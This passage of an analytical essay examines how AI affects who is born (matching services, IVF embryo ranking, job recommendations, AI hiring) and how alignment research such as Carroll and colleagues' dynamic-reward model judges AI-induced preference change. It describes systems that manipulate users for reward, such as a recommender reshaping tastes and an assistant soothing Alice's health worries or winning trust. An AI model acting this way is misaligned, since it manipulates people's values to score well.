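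A no-AI society could easily have a service like FirstDate, so a child of a FirstDate couple is not clearly AI-dependent. Singapore's government had been bringing graduates together through dinners, dances and trips abroad since 1984. But a no-AI Singapore would probably not have run this pilot in the same autumn with the same officers. FirstDate promises an end to "swipe fatigue", a complaint about other dating apps, and AI may well determine the order in which those apps show people. A couple can therefore owe their meeting to AI even if no AI matched them.

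Matching by values could also affect children's views, so AI may do more than reshuffle people. If Mina's parents met because both put success first, she is likely to hear about success from both of them. Other couples would have given their children a mixture of views. A country where many couples met this way might therefore have more children with strong views in either direction, even if the average view stayed the same. This is only a conjecture, because neither the Tokyo figures nor the descriptions of FirstDate include the couples' values or their children's.

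### Choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) gives AI a more direct way to affect who is born. A clinic fertilises several of a woman's eggs, watches the embryos grow for some days and transfers one to her womb. Embryologists have traditionally chosen which embryo to transfer by looking at the embryos' shape. Several companies now sell software that uses images to rank the embryos by their estimated chance of leading to a pregnancy.

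In 2024 Peter Illingworth and colleagues reported a randomised trial of software that chooses embryos in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,066 patients at fourteen clinics in Australia and Europe. The software chose the embryo for half of the patients, and embryologists chose in the usual way for the other half. The pregnancy rate was 46.5 per cent with the software and 48.2 per cent without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the results do not rule out that the software was worse than the embryologists by more than a small margin set in advance.

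The two methods may be about equally good for a patient and still produce different children, because two embryos with the same chance of becoming a baby can become different babies. Whenever the software and an embryologist would choose different embryos for the same patient, AI changes who is born first. The trial compares the groups' pregnancy rates, which do not show how often this happens.

This case is much clearer than the one about milliseconds, but the cautious claim cannot settle it, because all the embryos in the laboratory dish may have been conceived on the same afternoon rather than a month apart. Each grew from its own egg and sperm, however, and on the Origin View this is enough to make them different people. The case also fits poorly with the definition of AI-dependent people as those who would never have been conceived without AI, because the child that the software chooses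 would have been conceived anyway. In the no-AI society, the embryo might stay in a freezer, or the clinic might discard it. Either way, nobody would grow up to hold any values, so the argument about Mina's values applies to that child with "been born" in place of "been conceived".

If the first transfer fails, or if the parents want a second child, the clinic may thaw and use the embryo it passed over. The same two children could then be born in both histories, but in opposite orders. Both would be shared people, and we could ask what the elder would have valued if born second.

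IVF accounts for fewer than one in a hundred births worldwide, so for now it adds little to $f$. It is still the clearest example of using AI to choose between possible people, because the embryos are in the same dish and a record may show which one the software ranked highest.

### Who gets the job

Within weeks, AI can change who holds a job. The largest experiments on this come from the professional network LinkedIn, whose People You May Know feature uses machine-learning models to suggest new contacts. The models predict whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and how much the two will then interact. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave different versions of the feature to more than 20 million members. Some versions suggested more people who shared many contacts with the member, and others more people who shared few.

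Researchers then credited a contact with a new job if a member joined a company where that contact had reported working at least a year earlier, and the two had already been connected for at least a year. Sociable and ambitious people may have more contacts and also change jobs more often, which would make a plain comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used only the differences in contacts that the random assignment had caused.

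New contacts led to the most job moves when they were moderately distant, sharing some connections with the member but not many. Closer contacts and those with almost no shared connections led to fewer moves. Distant contacts helped more than close ones in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, and less in other industries. Each new contact had well under a one per cent chance of leading to a job, but members made about two billion of them during the 2019 experiments alone.

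Because the groups were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that adjusting a recommendation system changes who works where. But every group received suggestions from some version of the software, so the experiments don't show what would happen without it. LinkedIn recorded 600,000 new jobs during the 2019 experiments, and we can't say how many of them depended on the software's choices. The researchers also didn't follow the people who would otherwise have filled those jobs.

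Employers also use AI to choose among applicants. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment with 70,000 people who had applied for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants, a human recruiter interviewed others, and the rest could choose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants assigned to the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to still be in the job after a month than those assigned to a human. Some people therefore got jobs that they would not have got after an interview with a human.

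Ada Aka, Emil Palikot and two colleagues ran another experiment, also reported in 2025, with 37,000 applicants for a junior software developer post. They randomly assigned applicants either to the usual CV screening or to a process that began with an AI interview. Candidates who passed either stage then faced the same final interview, and the interviewers did not know which process had selected them. About 53 per cent of those from the AI process passed, against 29 per cent of those from CV screening. The AI also tended to favour younger applicants with less experience and fewer advanced qualifications.

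That last result is most directly relevant to claims about values. If younger people in Ken's country care less about privacy than older people do, wide use of the AI process would make the country's software developers as a group less concerned about privacy without changing anybody's mind, as in one version of the chief justice's case. Neither hiring experiment measured the applicants' values, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

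New jobs also affect who is born. Someone who takes a job in another city because of a suggested contact will meet new people there and may have children with one of them. This effect could well be larger than that of official matchmaking, since far more people change jobs than join a service like Tokyo's. To measure it, researchers would have to follow LinkedIn's randomly assigned groups for a decade or more and compare whom their members married and when their children were born.

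## 2022 to 2026: AI research that compares a person with and without AI

Nearly every adult alive in 2026 would also exist if nobody had built chatbots, so the question of what they would have valued without AI has an answer for most people who use it today. AI researchers have tried to state that question precisely enough for a machine to use the answer.

This research began with recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or posts a person sees next. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a system trained to keep people engaged over a long period can increase engagement by changing what they like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. They propose comparing these changes with "natural preference shifts", meaning how the same user's tastes would develop without the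 system's steering. Ideally, they would observe a user who could see everything on offer and choose freely. No such user exists, so they estimate how tastes would develop if the system showed items at random.

The researchers tested the idea only on simulated users, whose true tastes they could know. A recommender trained for long-term engagement averaged 7.5 on engagement, against 5.7 for one trained to optimize only one step ahead. When the same recommendations were rated by the tastes that users would have developed with the random system, the long-term recommender averaged −1.1 and the one-step recommender 2.0. Training the long-term recommender to stay close to users' original and natural tastes lowered its engagement to 5.3 but raised its score on the second measure to 4.6.

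A random feed is still quite different from a society without AI. It draws on the same pool of videos, many of which people made so that a recommender would promote them, and the user's friends keep watching the ordinary feed.

### A reward function that changes

The model that Carroll and colleagues published in 2024 covers any AI system that deals with a person over time. It extends a standard tool, the Markov decision process, in which a system moves through a series of states by choosing actions, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. In the extended version, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the reward function can change:

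$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the system. $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects her judgments, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function she has in that state. $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, so the system can change the person as well as the world.

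Alice told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food and later changed her mind. In the paper's version, the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health brings higher scores than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

The paper gives no numbers for Alice, so these are invented, modeled on its example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Alice is either worried or soothed. Each week the assistant either does nothing or soothes her and orders a burger. Doing nothing scores 0 whether she is worried or soothed, and she is worried the next week. Soothing her scores −10 if she is worried and +10 if she is already soothed, and she is soothed the next week. The totals over ten weeks depend on whether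 the worried Alice or the soothed Alice does the scoring.

| Whose judgment counts | Soothe every week | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as she is each week | 80 | 0 |
| Alice as she is at the end | 100 | 0 |
| Alice as she was at the start | −100 | 0 |
| Alice as she would have been without the assistant | −100 | 0 |

The best assistant soothes her by the first two standards and leaves her alone by the third. But that last assistant would also hold her to her original wishes if she later changed her mind for good reasons, which the paper calls "reward lock-in".

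The last row is the one that matters for the no-AI comparison. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. The "natural reward evolution" is the probability distribution over the series of cognitive states that the person would go through under that policy, and a system influences her if it produces a different distribution. They call the matching notion of alignment Natural Shifts Reward:

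$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

At each step $t$ up to the horizon $H$, this standard scores the system's actions by the reward functions the person might have had by then without the system, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that without the assistant, Alice would have had a good blood test and stopped worrying after five weeks. The best assistant by this standard would do nothing for five weeks and then order the burgers, for a total score of 50. It would follow the change of mind she would have had anyway, and lock-in would not occur.

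The standard can still lead to bad results. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but left alone he never pursues it. An assistant that serves the wishes Derek has when left alone will push him into poetry, and he will hate being a poet.

The model also cannot distinguish good influence from bad. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, into exercising, and once she has more energy she is glad it did. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Most people would side with Bob as he was before the conspiracy theories, but many would side with Diana as she is after the nudges. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure alone may not settle which version of a person an assistant should serve.

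### One person in every history

The transition function $T$ always leads from one cognitive state of a person to another cognitive state of the same person, and nothing in the model represents the case where that person never existed. This isn't a problem for Alice, because nothing her assistant does over ten weeks or ten years can affect whether her parents conceived her. Nor is it a problem for Ken, or for Mina if "the system" means the tutor she used at school.

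If the system is the matching service that introduced Mina's parents, or AI as a whole, the reference is undefined, because Mina has no cognitive state under the inaction policy. Setting $\Pr(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$ to zero for every $\theta$ doesn't fix the formula, because the inner sum is then zero whatever Mina's assistant does, and a flattering assistant scores the same as an honest one. Looking only at the rare inaction histories in which she exists by luck meets the same objection as the comparison based on Roberts's argument about chances.

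Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also represent a whole society, with $\theta$ as the combined preferences of its members. The reference is then defined, since the preferences of people in Ken's country have an average in either history. But an assistant that followed this reference would serve Mina partly according to the opinions of Ada, who will never exist.

A more cautious standard from the same paper also has a problem in Ada's case. It accepts a policy only if every reachable reward function rates it at least as highly as inaction. A reward function is reachable if the person could come to have it under some policy. The standard protects both Alice's worried self and her soothed self. If we extended it to a population, Ada's reward function would be reachable because she exists under inaction, so she could veto any AI system that she rated below doing nothing.

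### Experiments on writing and conversation

Researchers have also made the comparison with real people, by giving an AI system to some and not to others. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set to favour one side. Their posts leaned more toward that side, and so did their answers in a later survey.

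A larger study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, its two experiments had 2,582 participants, whose attitudes moved toward the position of a biased autocomplete tool. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text, and that warnings made little difference.

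*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. It proposes that reading AI suggestions and deciding whether to accept them takes up much of the effort writers would otherwise put into having ideas. The writers did not notice any influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Conversation with AI can also shift opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model or read a message it had written, and then rated their agreement again. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), that study had 76,977 participants and covered 19 models and 707 issues,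 and further training and prompting did far more than model size to make a model persuasive.

Persuasive effects shrink over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with participants months later. The AI's effect was still detectable, at about 14 per cent of its original size, but the human persuaders' effect was not. One of the paper's studies compared the model Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers for the charity Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

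Shifts in moral judgments may last longer, though there is less evidence for this. Teng and colleagues found that shifts were still present after two weeks, even though participants thought the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. Participants' opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted much less consistently, which suggests that the chatbot changed particular ratings rather than their whole moral outlook. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), one model argued for keeping to moral duties and another for producing the best overall results. Both shifted people's moral leanings for at least two weeks, though the shift toward duties had partly faded by then.

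AI's influence can also be welcome. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which guided conversations with an AI made them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate, at 0.41 standard deviations, and had not shrunk after 14 days.

In two of their experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a person. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved toward AI and away from people, but only when the conversations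 were personal. Everyone in that study talked to an AI, so it compares topics of conversation and doesn't show how preferences would have changed over a month without AI. If such a shift lasted, it would change how people spend their evenings, and so perhaps which children they have.

The non-identity problem doesn't arise in any of these experiments. The participants were alive before the researchers assigned them to groups, so these are same-person comparisons, as in the blood-pressure trial. An experiment with Mina in 2060 would be just as sound, because its baseline would be Mina without that conversation.

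### Why the effects do not add up to a society

One obstacle to multiplying these effects by the number of people who use AI is that the control groups also live in a society where AI is widely used. They read posts that other people wrote with it, and they may have talked to a chatbot that morning, so the experiments measure the effect of one more exposure.

AI can also influence people who don't use it, through the writing of people who do. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write about politics with and without AI, and 11,091 others to judge the writers by their texts. With AI, the writers seemed more opinionated and more competent. A further 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and were persuaded more by their writing, when the AI distorted perceptions more. A comparison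 between people who use AI and people who don't will miss any influence that reaches both.

Another gap is the effect of repeated exposure. *Talk2AI* (2026) observes that studies often measure attitudes straight after a single exposure, and its own participants discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks. How much repetition matters depends on whether the part of an effect that remains keeps fading. In an invented example, a conversation moves someone by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 per cent of the shift is left after a month. If the remainder keeps fading at that rate, one such conversation a month will move her at most $5/(1-0.4)$, or about 8 points, from where she began. If instead 14 per cent of every shift is permanent, monthly conversations will move her more than 8 points every year until she reaches the end of the scale. A single follow-up can't show which case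 is closer to the truth.

Most of these researchers told the AI which way to push people's views, whereas in ordinary use assistants may push some people left and others right. But Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's position.

Even a perfect sum of these effects would measure only how AI changed people's minds. By 2060, much of the difference between Ken's country and the society without AI may come from different people having been born.

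### Proposals that judge how values change

Some recent proposals concern whether an AI system changes people in an acceptable way. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should set limits on how it does so. They tentatively propose five limits, and would let a system try to improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, only within them.

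One of them, bounded influence, still needs a baseline. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a reference policy $\pi_0$, and caps the difference both at each step and in total:

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

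Here $d$ measures how far apart two sets of preferences are. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of $\pi_0$ open, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. This works well for Mina, because she would have existed with a human tutor too. If $\pi_0$ were a society without AI, she would have no preferences under it, and the limit would be meaningless. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences already involve discrimination or addiction.

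Another of the limits, epistemic integrity, compares a person only with herself a moment earlier. It requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences not grow on average. The assistant that hid the neighbours' thanks from Ken would break this rule, but the one that gave him accurate figures about prison sentences would not. The rule applies equally to Mina, since it involves no comparison with a world without AI. However, it would allow an assistant to gradually pull her back toward her old values, as long as it didn't mislead her about any fact.

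Reflective endorsement is a test of whether the person, at the end of the period, approves of how things went. It also avoids the non-identity problem, but a thorough enough manipulation would pass, much as the victim of Magnusson's cult thanks the people who brainwashed him. Of the remaining two limits, one concerns conflict between a person's wants and her deeper commitments, and the other concerns keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants. Both can apply to someone who would never have existed without AI, as can the process accounts in philosophy.

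*DeliberationBench* (2026) tests whether talking to an AI changes people's views in the same direction as deliberative polls did. In these polls, organisers survey a group of citizens before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. The citizens are not the people who talk to the AI, so this is a different-people comparison. It is harmless because nobody claims that the AI's users would have ended up with the citizens' opinions, only that a change resembling theirs is less suspect. A critic could apply this test to Mina, but it assumes that the polls were a good process. It also suits policy questions, for which a few days of discussion may be enough, better than the question of what place success should have in a life.

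Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system's target should be the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than preferences. They argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. We could then criticise Mina's tutor for being a bad teacher without asking what Mina would otherwise have valued. But Mina will have a stake in standards that people negotiate before she is born, and somebody else would have to speak for the pupils of 2040, whoever they turn out to be.

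In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects to using any fixed statement of values as the sole target for AI. He argues that facts about what people choose can't settle what they ought to choose, that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and that AI changes the world until old definitions no longer fit it. He says a specification becomes a trap when it can no longer be revised. If engineers wrote the values of a society without AI into an assistant, that would be a clear case of the trap, because the people who held those values could never revise them.

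An assistant that keeps learning from Mina avoids that mistake, but it may be learning values that an earlier system produced by deceiving her. Spizzirri describes a similar danger with consent. An assistant can win people's trust because trusting users are easier to help, and those users may then agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Someone still has to judge whether the assistant won that trust fairly.
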